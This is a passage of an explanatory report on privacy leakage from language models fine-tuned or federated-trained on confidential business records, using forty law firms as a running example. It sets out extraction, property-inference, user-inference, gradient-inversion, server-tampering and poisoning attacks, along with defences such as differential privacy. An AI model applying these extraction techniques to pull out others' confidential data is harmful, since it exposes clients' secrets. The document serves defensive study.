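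The current version of the paper addresses part of this. Text generated for one book matched an unrelated book at an average score of 11.1 per cent, while the models trained on Murakami averaged 48.5 per cent on other authors' books. Coincidence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole score. The comparison does not show how much of the score came from phrases in the prompts, because a summary of one book contains few phrases from another. The new version also reports that, of the words counted as recalled from other authors' books, 76.6 per cent came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 per cent from runs of 50 or more. Counting only those long runs, the models reproduced roughly 3 per cent of a book on average, but GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*.

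Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, but he disputes how much came out. The evidence that fine-tuning has this effect is strong. He also estimates that generating the GPT-4o results cost about $11,500, or about $140 per book, and argues that nobody would pay that for scattered fragments of a book that sells for much less. That objection matters in copyright law but matters little for confidential records, because firm A's merger terms are not on sale and a few of them might be worth far more than $140 to a rival.

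The more popular books were reproduced more fully, so a contract that a vendor used once in fine-tuning should be harder to recover. But the task that triggered the reproduction was expanding a summary into finished text, which is also what a contract-drafting assistant does.

### Customising a pooled model

Suppose the vendor tests its pooled model, finds no leaks, and then lets each of the forty firms fine-tune a private copy. Firm B trains its copy on its own contracts to match its house style. These are genuine records from the same pool, in the same format as firm A's, so the training might restore the model's ability to recall firm A's terms, even though firm B wanted only better drafts. No experiment has measured this on a pooled business model, but the vendor's test would be weak evidence that the customised copies don't leak.

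A pooled model can still leak data between firms when each firm has its own adapter, because the weights under the adapters were trained on every firm's data. It is safer to start each firm's fine-tuning from a base model that was not trained on any customer's records. Customers then lose what the model would have learned from one another's data, which may be why the vendor pooled it.

A vendor that still builds customised copies on the pooled model can at least repeat its leakage tests on those copies. Before opening the service, it could fine-tune a trial copy on one firm's contracts and check whether the other firms' terms become easier to extract. It should also keep the weights on its own servers, because a customer that holds them can fine-tune on any data, as often as it likes, without the vendor seeing the results.

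## Confidential information that leaks without being quoted

Most of the experiments described so far looked for specific text from a model's training data, such as a clause, an address or a number. But much confidential business information has no fixed wording. A client's lowest acceptable price may be worded differently in a memo and an email. A product's failure rate, or a firm's habit of conceding liability late in a negotiation, exists only as a pattern across many records. A planned merger may leave traces in a dozen documents that never mention it.

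The table shows four ways such information could reach firm B.

| What leaks | Example from the law firms |
|---|---|
| A record in other words | Firm A's memo puts its client's lowest price at $40 a share. The assistant tells firm B that a seller in this position would probably settle in the low forties. |
| A fact inferred from several records | Firm A deleted every mention of a planned merger from its files, but the assistant names both companies when firm B asks which rivals might combine. |
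| A property of a whole dataset | Firm B learns that sellers accept unlimited liability in 70 per cent of firm A's contracts. |
| The use of a company's data | Firm B learns that the vendor trained on a drug company's contracts, which suggests that another of the forty firms is advising that company. |

### Disclosure in other words

Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose restricted material even if it hasn't memorized any passage word for word. They give the example of an employee outside the personnel department who learns the company's pay policies from its assistant.

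Training a model not to copy text may not stop it from revealing the same information in other words. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a way to steer Pythia 2.8B away from repeating its training text. At a weak setting, the model made fewer exact copies, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original without copying it rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. Some of the increase may come from former exact copies with a few words changed, which would disclose just as much. The measure is rough, because two texts on the same subject can be similar without any leak.

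Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants to protect. *Obliviate* (2025) aims to protect copyright, which mainly covers wording. It tries to prevent only exact reproduction, and calls it "generally desirable" for models to learn concepts from their training data. That would not be enough for firm A, which needs to keep the price confidential however it is worded.

### Facts that no record states

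A model can combine hints from separate records into a fact that none of them contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short documents that each gave the distance or direction between a place with a made-up label, such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but that fact was not in any of the documents. When asked to name the hidden cities, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time.

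This probably happens because the model's weights already encode where Paris is, so treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris lowers the loss on all the distances at once. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing. This suggests that the fine-tuned models identified the cities during training rather than recalling distances when asked.

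In a second task, which resembles learning a failure rate, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual coin flips, then asked how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models often gave wrong answers, but the researchers could classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly from the probabilities the models assigned to the two options.

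Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to take the risky option in a series of choices, and that some then described themselves as risky. A model trained mainly on firm A's negotiations might similarly reveal to firm B where firm A usually concedes.

These experiments made the inference easier than it would be with real contracts. Each hidden city had about 5,000 documents and a consistent label, while a merger might have a dozen documents and no label. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that realistic cases require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are much more capable. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*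 (2025) concludes that models need a lot of training data before they can chain facts without writing out the steps. An assistant that writes out its reasoning might need less data, because it could recall the hints one at a time and combine them in its answer.

Deleting a stated fact may not protect it. After firm A removes every sentence about the merger, its files might still contain a competition-law memo on two companies' market shares, retention bonuses for one company's directors, and a lease with a new right to terminate early. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports the same weakness in redacting prompts before sending them to a model. In 20 texts that identified a person or organisation only through context, a small judge model rated the target as still identifiable at least 95 per cent of the time. Removing the context would have made the prompts useless, and a contract without its commercial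 context would be equally poor training data.

However, a correct answer about a merger is weak evidence of a leak. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) points out that competitors can infer a pending acquisition from public traces such as company filings and job adverts. As with the break fee, the answer needs to be compared with one from a model trained without firm A's files.

### Estimating a property of the training data

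Property inference means estimating what proportion of the training records have some characteristic. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested it on conversations between patients and doctors. They built nine training sets of 6,500 conversations each, in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were female, and fine-tuned a model on each set. They then tried to recover the percentage from each model.

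The simpler attack needs only ordinary access to the model. The attacker sends an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and collects 2,000 continuations for each of three openings. Another model labels the patient in each continuation as male or female, or discards the text if it is unclear. The share labelled female is the attacker's estimate of the share of female patients in the training data. On versions of Llama 3 trained to predict whole conversations, the average error was about one percentage point. With 500 samples, it was below two points. Asking the model directly for the percentage gave an average error of nearly 13 points, about the same as always answering 50 per cent.

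When Huang and colleagues trained the models only on the doctors' answers, the error of the simple attack rose to 14.5 points, because a patient's sex appears mostly in the question. In their second attack, the attacker fine-tunes several dozen reference models on similar conversations with known percentages, from 20 to 80, and counts how often each one uses telltale words such as "ovaries". The attacker then fits a small statistical model that predicts the percentage from the word counts, and applies it to the target. This reduced the error to 8.8 points, but the attacker needs similar data and, ideally, the vendor's base model. In one test, starting from a different base model raised the error from about 7 points to about 20.

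Training on answers alone would do little to hide how often sellers accept unlimited liability, because the answers are the clauses themselves. The closest comparison is diagnoses, which appear in both the patients' questions and the doctors' replies. Even with answers-only training, the simple attack on Llama 3 estimated the share of digestive disorders to within 1.8 percentage points of the true 12.7 per cent, whereas the model's output before fine-tuning was 4.6 points off. The attack did badly on childbirth, missing the true share of 10.6 per cent by 7.7 points.

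A vendor can train a finished model to show a false proportion. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) generated answers and trained the model to prefer those from the under-represented group. On prompts not used to train the defence, the attacker's error rose from 4.2 to 11.7 points, and in the main tests answer quality hardly changed. However, some word counts still tracked the true percentage closely, and the vendor has to know in advance which property to hide. The defence suits properties that don't matter to the task, such as the income of a shop's customers when the model only answers their questions, but a drafting assistant that misrepresented how often sellers accept unlimited liability would give bad advice.

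### Detecting whether a company's data was used

User inference asks whether any of a person's or company's data was in the training set. Unlike membership inference, it doesn't require a copy of a suspected training record. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave the attacker a few other documents by the same author. For each document x, the attacker compares the probability under the fine-tuned model with the probability under a reference model that never saw the author's data, usually the base model:

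T = average of ln(p_fine-tuned(x) / p_reference(x))

A high T suggests that the model has learned this author's writing style, and therefore that the author contributed data. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, on three datasets. The success rate below is how often a contributor scored higher than a non-contributor. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Authors in the dataset | Success rate |
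|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 88% |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 users | 56% |

Of the three, the news websites are the most like companies. With a single email, the attack had a success rate of 73 per cent on Enron. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-contributors, it identified only 4.4 per cent of the Enron contributors, so it gives grounds for suspicion more often than proof. It also needs token probabilities. The work by Ilić and colleagues shows that attacks on individual records have become much stronger since 2023, so a newer version of this attack might do better.

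Kandpal and colleagues also derived limits on the score, assuming that the model reproduces its training mixture perfectly and that the reference model learned from everyone else's data:

ln α + KL < T ≤ α × χ²

Here α is the company's share of the training data, and KL and χ² are two standard measures of how much its documents differ from everyone else's. For one of forty equal contributors, ln α is about −3.7, so the score is positive whenever KL is above 3.7. A single phrase would be enough if firm A put it in every document and it appeared in fewer than one in forty of the other firms' documents. If firm A supplied half the data and its documents were equally distinctive, the upper limit would be twenty times as high.

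### When a market norm is really one firm's practice

A firm's share of the pooled contracts matters just as much when the vendor says that its model has learned only general market practice. Suppose sellers accept unlimited liability in 70 per cent of firm A's contracts and in 30 per cent of everyone else's. Firm B measures the rate in the whole pool with an error of one percentage point. To work out firm A's rate, it subtracts the other firms' contribution and divides by firm A's share, so the smaller the share, the larger the error in the result. The last column assumes that firm B knows the other firms' rate exactly.

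| Firm A's position | Rate in the pool | Rate without firm A | Error in firm B's figure for firm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of forty equal firms | 31% | 30% | 40 points |
| One of two equal firms | 50% | 30% | 2 points |
| Dominant, with 80% of contracts | 62% | 30% | 1.25 points |

With forty equal firms, the assistant can tell firm B that about three sellers in ten accept unlimited liability without revealing anything useful about firm A. The advice would be nearly the same if any one firm left, so we can reasonably call it shared knowledge. The forty firms could still object together if only a few of them had known the pattern before, as with the manufacturer's warning signs of machine failure. Firm B might also get closer to firm A's own rate by writing prompts in firm A's house style. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

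If only two firms contributed, firm B knows its own rate, so anything the model adds beyond firm B's own records and the base model came from firm A. If there are more firms but firm A dominates, the "market norm" is mostly firm A's practice. Firm B would have to guess the smaller firms' rate, but a 10-point error in that guess would shift its estimate of firm A's rate by only 2.5 points.

A vendor can reduce this imbalance by limiting how much each customer contributes. In one test, Kandpal and colleagues planted contributors in the news data who used the same ten-token phrase in every article. Limiting each of them to five articles instead of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 77 per cent to almost chance. Such a limit is practical only when a vendor has many customers, and would not help with only two.

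### Asking what would change without one customer

The comparison with and without firm A suggests a general test for leakage: would the answer change if the vendor removed this customer's data and trained again? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined such a test for single documents:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x when trained with x − average accuracy on x when trained without x

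To estimate this, they trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of the documents. Stock-market articles written from a template scored about 0.04, because many near-copies remained when one was missing. A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. The test therefore distinguished common text from details that came from one source, much as one might roughly distinguish a market norm from a client's secret. To apply it to the law firms, the vendor would compare the answers firm B receives from models trained with and without all of firm A's records.

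Comparing the pooled model with the base model instead would count everything firm B learned as leakage. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same criticism of privacy tests that compare what people knew before and after a data release, since those tests would treat the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) argues that inferring a smoker's raised cancer risk from that finding does not violate the smoker's privacy. By this reasoning, a norm learned from thirty-nine other firms is not firm A's secret, even if it describes firm A accurately.

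The test can miss a real leak when someone else holds the same secret. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Removing Ada's answer leaves Byron's, which also reveals something about her. In a merger, firm A might act for the buyer and another of the forty firms for the seller, so both would hold the agreement with the 3.65 per cent fee. If the vendor removed only firm A's files, the model could still produce the fee from the other firm's copy, and the vendor would wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object more broadly that accurate inference from other people's records can itself disclose private information. In the merger case, the vendor would need to remove the records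 of everyone who holds the fee in confidence, and would first have to find out who they are.

Copies of a document within one firm cause a similar error if the vendor removes only one at a time. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models on random halves of a set of questions and answers, some of which had near-duplicates. Removing a record had about a third as much effect when its near-duplicates remained, but the models' answers matched records with near-duplicates about five times as closely. Twenty drafts of one agreement could therefore each look harmless while together making the fee easy to extract.

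The test can also count too much as leakage. If firm A supplied 80 per cent of the contracts, removing them would change almost every answer, including how well the assistant drafts a routine clause. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) discusses similar tests in copyright, which check whether a model's output stays close to that of a model without access to a protected work. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the earlier paper argues that such tests do not capture the complexities of copyright law. They do not capture those of confidentiality either, because a changed answer shows only that firm A's data mattered. Firm A and the vendor still have to agree which of the things the model learned from that data were secret.

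## Federated training and what it leaves exposed

It is also useful to ask what would change without one customer when examining federated training, in which the forty law firms keep their contracts and send the vendor only model updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phones, because the photos and messages on them were too private or too bulky to collect in one place. With federated training, the vendor would have no store of the law firms' contracts to lose or misuse, but firm A's contracts would still shape the model that firm B uses.

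### One round with three firms

The standard procedure is federated averaging. Suppose three firms take part, and consider a single weight in the model, which starts the round at 0.50. The server sends all three firms the current model. Each firm trains its copy on its own contracts, often for several passes, and sends back the result. The server then averages the results, giving each firm influence in proportion to its number of contracts:

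new weight = sum over firms of (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of contracts firm k holds, n is the total, and wₖ is the weight that firm k sends back.

| Firm | Contracts | Weight after its own training | Change | Change × contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +40 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −30 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +30 |

The last column adds up to 40. Dividing that by the 1,000 contracts gives a change of 0.04, so the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54. The server sends the new model to all three firms and the next round begins. Without firm A, the weight would have stayed at 0.50. Firm A's contracts have therefore changed the model that firm B now holds, although no contract left firm A's machines.

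Averaging dilutes each firm's contribution. Firm A moved the weight by 0.40 in its own copy but by only 0.04 in the shared model. Pooled fine-tuning also dilutes firm A's contracts, because it mixes them with everyone else's. In the simplest version of the method, each firm takes one training step per round, using all its contracts. McMahan and colleagues show that averaging these steps gives exactly the same step as training on the pooled contracts. Keeping the contracts in separate places does not, by itself, change what the model learns from them.

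In practice, firms take many training steps per round, because this can cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The resulting model then differs from one trained on pooled data, and only experiments can show whether it memorizes less.

### What the server sees and what every firm receives

Federated training can expose firm A's contracts to the vendor through the updates, and to the other firms through the combined model. Secure aggregation lets the server add up the firms' updates without seeing any single one. This addresses the exposure to the vendor but not the exposure to the other firms.

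| What could go wrong | Does keeping contracts local prevent it? | Does secure aggregation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals firm A's contracts from the vendor | Yes | Not needed |
| The vendor reconstructs contracts from firm A's update | No | Yes, if the vendor is honest and enough firms take part |
| Firm B obtains firm A's terms from the combined model | No | No |

Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint report on federated training in June 2025 (AEPD, *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges*, 2025). They say the method reduces the impact of large data breaches, but they list leakage through model updates among the problems that nobody has fully solved.

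### Rebuilding text from an update

An update contains the changes that a firm's contracts made to the model, and someone who sees those changes can sometimes reconstruct the text. The simplest case is a part of the network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. When the model trains on one record, each weight changes in proportion to an error signal times its input, and the constant changes in proportion to the error signal alone.

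Suppose the inputs are 2 and 5 and the error signal is 0.1. The weights then change by 0.2 and 0.5, and the constant changes by 0.1. Dividing each weight's change by the constant's change recovers the inputs. Near the start of a language model, these inputs are the numbers that represent tokens, so an attacker can convert them back into words.

This stops working when several records share an update. If a second record has inputs 4 and 1 and an error signal of 0.3, the combined changes are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing the first two by the third now gives 3.5 and 2, which match neither record.

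Other attacks search for the records instead. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual approach. The attacker starts with a batch of random records, computes the update it would cause, and adjusts the batch until that update matches the real one. This requires the model's exact weights, which the server has. Text is harder to recover this way than images because tokens come from a fixed list and can't be adjusted by small amounts, but some recent methods recover text almost perfectly.

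Search-based attacks become harder as the number of records per update grows, and *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts their limit at about a dozen records. That limit may not last, since *SOMP* (2026) reports better reconstruction than earlier attacks on text, with the largest gains on long texts and larger batches. According to *TIGER* (2026), people may underestimate the risk because existing attacks fail on large batches, or on updates that clients have rounded or added noise to.

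### Adding updates without seeing them

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, observed that the server needs only the sum of the updates. In their protocol, each pair of participants agrees on a random number that one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If firms A and B agree on 17, A and C on 52, and B and C on 8, then A can add 69 to its update while B subtracts 9 and C subtracts 60, and the server still gets the correct sum.

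| Firm | Real contribution | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +17 − 52 | 5 |
| B | −30 | −17 + 8 | −39 |
| C | +30 | +52 − 8 | 74 |
| Total | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The server gets the right total, but firm A's masked number reveals nothing about its real contribution. In the full protocol, the masks come from a wide range and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked number looks completely random.

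If firm C loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. The participants therefore hold pieces of one another's secrets, which let the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on each contribution stops the server from using those pieces to expose a firm whose message arrived late. The protocol needs more than half the participants to finish, and a larger share if the server might lie about who dropped out.

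The protocol hides everything except what can be inferred from the total, which can be a lot when there are few participants. If only firms A and B took part, the averaged weight would be 0.525. Firm B knows that it sent 0.40, so if it also knows how many contracts each firm has, it can work out that firm A sent 0.90. It could repeat this for every weight and then try to reconstruct firm A's contracts from the full update. With forty firms, it would get only the combined update of the other thirty-nine. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) concerns attacks by fellow participants and describes earlier methods of recovering text from updates as attacks by the server. Protection designed only against a curious vendor may therefore be incomplete.

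### A server that tampers with the model

Secure aggregation also depends on the server sending every client an unaltered model. Shi and colleagues showed how a dishonest server could get around this protection. Before the round, the server alters an adapter near the model's input so that each training record changes a different small set of weights, and only once. This avoids the mixing that made the division fail in the two-record example. The server sends this version to one chosen client and sends the others a version in which the corresponding weights hardly change during training. The masks still cancel, but the total for those weights comes almost entirely from the chosen client.

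The researchers simulated ten clients with 800 records each. The server recovered between 59 and 80 per cent of the chosen client's records in all but one of the main tests, and 53 per cent in the other. The quality of the recovered text depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The text was nearly exact with the simplest optimiser, but recognisable and garbled with AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which gave phrases such as "the Great Wall towards China". The researchers scored recovered texts by similarity of meaning, which can be high even when a figure is wrong, so a detail such as a break fee might not be recovered correctly.

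To prepare the adapter, the server also needed sample texts like the target's. When the samples came from a different dataset, the recovery rate ranged from 25 to 74 per cent. The tampering barely affected the model's accuracy, so a client would be unlikely to notice it from performance alone. Shi and colleagues suggest inspecting adapters for repeated rows and unusual starting values. They expect that disguising these signs would weaken the attack.

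The firms could also check that they had all received the same model, because the server must send different versions to single out one client. If the server sent everyone the tampered version, it could still recover records from the mixture, but it wouldn't know which firm each record came from. This would do little to protect firm A, because a merger agreement names the parties.

This attack exposes contracts to the vendor, not to firm B. Firm B could more easily get at them through the combined model, which it receives every round without breaking any rule.

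### How much a federated model repeats

*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the common belief that averaging leaves only general knowledge in the combined model. Four clients fully fine-tuned Llama models on Enron emails for 60 rounds, using each email only once. After each round, the researchers took 100 of the emails the clients had just trained on, gave the combined model the first 80 per cent of each, and compared its continuation with the real ending.

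The eight-billion-parameter model continued 0.4 per cent of the emails almost exactly in the first ten rounds and 1.5 per cent in the last ten. In the last ten rounds, a one-billion-parameter model did so for 1.0 per cent of the emails and a 13-billion-parameter model for 2.0 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent probably overstates how much the model would repeat later, because the researchers tested emails immediately after training on them. An attacker would also need four fifths of the email. The continuations were less accurate when the researchers supplied only 30 per cent of it or replaced many of the words with synonyms.

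The model reproduced short details more often than whole endings. After the final round, 10 of 100 continuations contained sensitive details that matched the original exactly. Several of the published examples are routine messages, such as stock-order confirmations and requests for computer access, which companies send many times with small changes. The clients trained on each email once, but they probably trained on its template many times, and the same would be true of contracts.

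Guo and colleagues found that text the model generated freely was more similar to the emails after fine-tuning than before. They give no base-model figure to compare with the 1.5 per cent, so the base model may have been able to produce some of those endings too.

A federated client also receives every intermediate version of the model. Guo and colleagues compared successive versions and favoured the tokens that had become more probable since the previous round. This increased leakage from the eight-billion-parameter model by 13.4 per cent according to their results, or 21.4 per cent according to their introduction. The gain was small on Reddit comments, which are short and varied. Firm B would see neither the weights nor the successive versions of an ordinary hosted model, so in this respect federated training gives it more information than pooled fine-tuning does.

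Models also memorize less with adapters than with full fine-tuning in federated training. Bossy and colleagues found up to ten times less memorization, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues' results were less encouraging, because their smaller models leaked little with adapters but also learned little from the data.

### Whether one customer's text brings out another's

Firm B would normally start from its own contracts, not from most of one of firm A's documents. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*. For each of four tasks, three clients trained Qwen2.5-3B for three rounds on separate sets of medical or scientific text. The researchers gave the combined model the first 30 tokens of one client's records and used plagiarism software to compare the output with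 the rest of the records. They also trained a model on the clients' pooled data. The table shows the share of openings that led to a match.

| Task | Match with the same client's text | Match with another client's text | Any match, federated | Any match, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.342% | 0.046% | 0.433% | 0.558% |
| Dialogue | 1.533% | 1.446% | 3.992% | 3.417% |
| Question answering | 1.450% | 0.813% | 2.917% | 2.150% |
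| Classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The software ignored matches shorter than 50 characters, and the model's typical answer in the classification task was a single token, so the zero for classification is not evidence of safety.

Many of the other matches may not be leaks either. Udsa and colleagues did not score a model without fine-tuning, so nobody knows how many matches it would have produced by chance. None of the matches between clients was word for word, and between 70 and 80 per cent were paraphrases that the software rated as doubtful. In the published examples, the shared words are often generic, such as mentions of high blood pressure and high cholesterol. In the dialogue task, the model's output from the first client's openings matched the other two clients' text slightly more often than the first client's own. If the model were recalling records, its output should most often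 match text from the client whose opening it received. Similar vocabulary across all three clients is a simpler explanation.

The missing baseline also weakens the comparison with pooled training. Udsa and colleagues saw no clear reduction in memorization from federated training. They contrast this with earlier work by Thakkar and colleagues, who planted invented phrases in the data and found a reduction. But if most matches in both columns are coincidences, the totals would be similar even if federated training had halved the real memorization. Invented phrases give clearer evidence because a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance.

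### What the 56.6 per cent figure counts

*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant could recover up to 56.6 per cent of the personal details that only another participant held. In a setting close to that of the law firms, five participants trained adapters on Chinese court documents for ten rounds. The attacker followed the rules of the training and had only its own documents and the combined model.

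The attacker took the 50 tokens before each name, address, birthday or other personal detail in its own documents and asked the model 15 times to continue them. A detail counted as recovered if any output began with it. The attack recovered 2,034 (22.9 per cent) of the 8,870 details that appeared in the victim's documents but not in the attacker's from the model Qwen1-8B.

To reach 56.6 per cent, the attacker also prompted the model with every shorter fragment before each detail, using about three million prompts to generate 45 million outputs. The attacker had first fine-tuned its own copy of the model to produce personal details, but this added less than half a percentage point to the larger attack's result. The attack produced an average of one new correct detail per 9,000 outputs, and a real attacker would have no list showing which outputs were correct.

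Anyone who generates 45 million plausible names, addresses and birthdays will match many real ones by chance. Hu and colleagues ran two kinds of test that help show how many. In one, they replaced every personal detail they had labelled in the training data with asterisks, retrained the model and repeated the attack. In the other, they ran the attack on the base model before federated training.

| Test | Recovered after training on the details | Recovered in the comparison | Difference |
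|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1, compared with masked training data | 2,034 | 2,017 | 17 |
| Qwen1, compared with its base model | 2,483 | 2,319 | 164 |
| Qwen1, larger set of prompts, compared with its base model | 5,165 | 4,919 | 246 |
| Baichuan2, compared with its base model | 2,568 | 2,566 | 2 |

Masking barely reduced the attack's success. If the model had learned most of the 2,034 details from the labelled text, masking them should have removed most of them from its outputs. Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The base model may already have learned from the court documents, which are public, and the labelling may have missed some details, leaving them in the training data. Only the second would mean that the details leaked through the federated training. The researchers also found that some of the recovered details were not in the masked data, so the model must have already known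 or guessed them.

In the base-model comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen1 produced 164 more details than the base model, a net gain of 1.8 per cent of the victim's details. It produced 682 that the base model did not, but missed 518 that the base model produced. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 682, which they see as confirmation that the model memorized details during federated training. The net gain is a better guide to the effect of training, because the outputs are random samples and even two runs of the same model would recover somewhat different sets. With the larger set of prompts, the gain was 2.8 per cent. With Baichuan2, it was almost nothing.

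To answer the objection that the models had already learned the documents before the experiment, Hu and colleagues also tested OLMo2 and Llama-2, which they say had not been trained on Chinese legal documents. After one round of federated training, the attack recovered 23.0 per cent of the victim's details from OLMo2 and 26.4 per cent from Llama-2. This makes it less likely that earlier exposure explains everything, but it does not rule out guessing. A round of training on court documents would teach a model which kinds of names and dates appear in them, and the researchers did not report how either model scored before that round. Attacks between different pairs of clients also had similar success rates, from 10.8 to 13.3 per cent with 10,000 prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack is robust, but one would also expect it if the model were mostly guessing common details.

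The experiment therefore supports attributing a gain of roughly zero to three percentage points to federated training, not 56.6. Some of that gain could come from better guessing rather than leakage. The gain could also understate the leakage, if fine-tuning made the model worse at guessing while it stored some of the victim's details.

A preliminary test in the same paper gives better evidence that federated models remember records. Hu and colleagues gave several models the openings of real training records and measured how closely each model's continuation matched the real text. The federated models came closer than the untrained model, but not as close as the model trained on all the data in one place. Learning the general style of court documents would explain some of the improvement, but together with the work on planted phrases, the test suggests that federated training reduces memorization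 without eliminating it.

### When a participant attacks, and who can check

Every client trained honestly in the experiments by Guo, Udsa and Hu. Al Mamun and colleagues tested their poisoning attack in a federation of ten clients, one of which trained only on planted examples aimed at 100 secrets held by the others. The attack extracted between 83 and 100 per cent of the secrets on all eleven models tested, and the combined model performed as well as before on standard tests. Each client made ten passes over its data in every round, which probably helped the attack.

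Secure aggregation makes such an attack harder to catch, because the server cannot examine the attacker's update on its own. The vendor also loses some of the checks that pooled fine-tuning allowed. It has no contracts to compare with the model's answers, so it cannot search for leaked terms or filter them out.

Firm A would have to do the checking itself. It receives each new version of the model, so it could test whether the model gives its break fee a higher probability than it did before the firm joined. But the other firms receive the same version, so they would already have copies by the time firm A found the fee. A more useful safeguard has to act before the update leaves firm A. For example, the firm could add noise to the update, which reduced leakage in Guo and colleagues' experiments but also made the model learn less.

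## Differential privacy and the choice between protecting records and protecting customers

Differential privacy (DP) lets a firm that adds noise to its updates calculate how much is enough. It limits how much the result of training can depend on any one item in the training data. Whoever sets the limit also chooses what counts as an item, which is called the privacy unit. It could be a single contract or everything that firm A supplied. For a vendor with forty customers, this choice matters more than any other setting, because a strong limit for each contract can leave a whole firm with no useful protection.

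### What ε and δ limit

DP compares two runs of one training procedure, one with the protected unit in the data and one without it. The procedure uses random numbers, so either run could produce many different models. According to Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and for any set S of possible results:

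Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Leaving δ aside, this means that what an observer learns from the model can change their odds that the unit was in the training data by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose firm B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain contract was in the training data. The table shows how sure firm B could become by observing the model.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Firm B's greatest possible certainty |
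|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ times | Practically 100% |

The allowance δ covers results that break the e^ε limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one contract at random from a pool of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

The same limit applies to firm A's break fee. Suppose a model trained without firm A's files would write 3.65 in one of every 200 drafts for a similar deal. If the vendor protects the whole firm with ε = 1, adding the files can raise that rate to at most 1 in 74, averaged over the randomness of training. With ε = 3 the limit is 1 in 10, and above ε = 5.3 it exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer restricts the rate. The true rate may be far below the limit.

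*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows and covers everything the model writes after training. It therefore does not weaken with any number of queries, which is a large advantage over rate limits and output filters, since those become less reliable as queries increase.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training by controlling each record's gradient, the list of weight changes that would lower the loss on that record. Each training step runs as follows:

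1. The program draws a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
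5. A program called a privacy accountant adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, which gives ε and δ at the end of training.

Here is one step for a model with only two weights, with C = 1.

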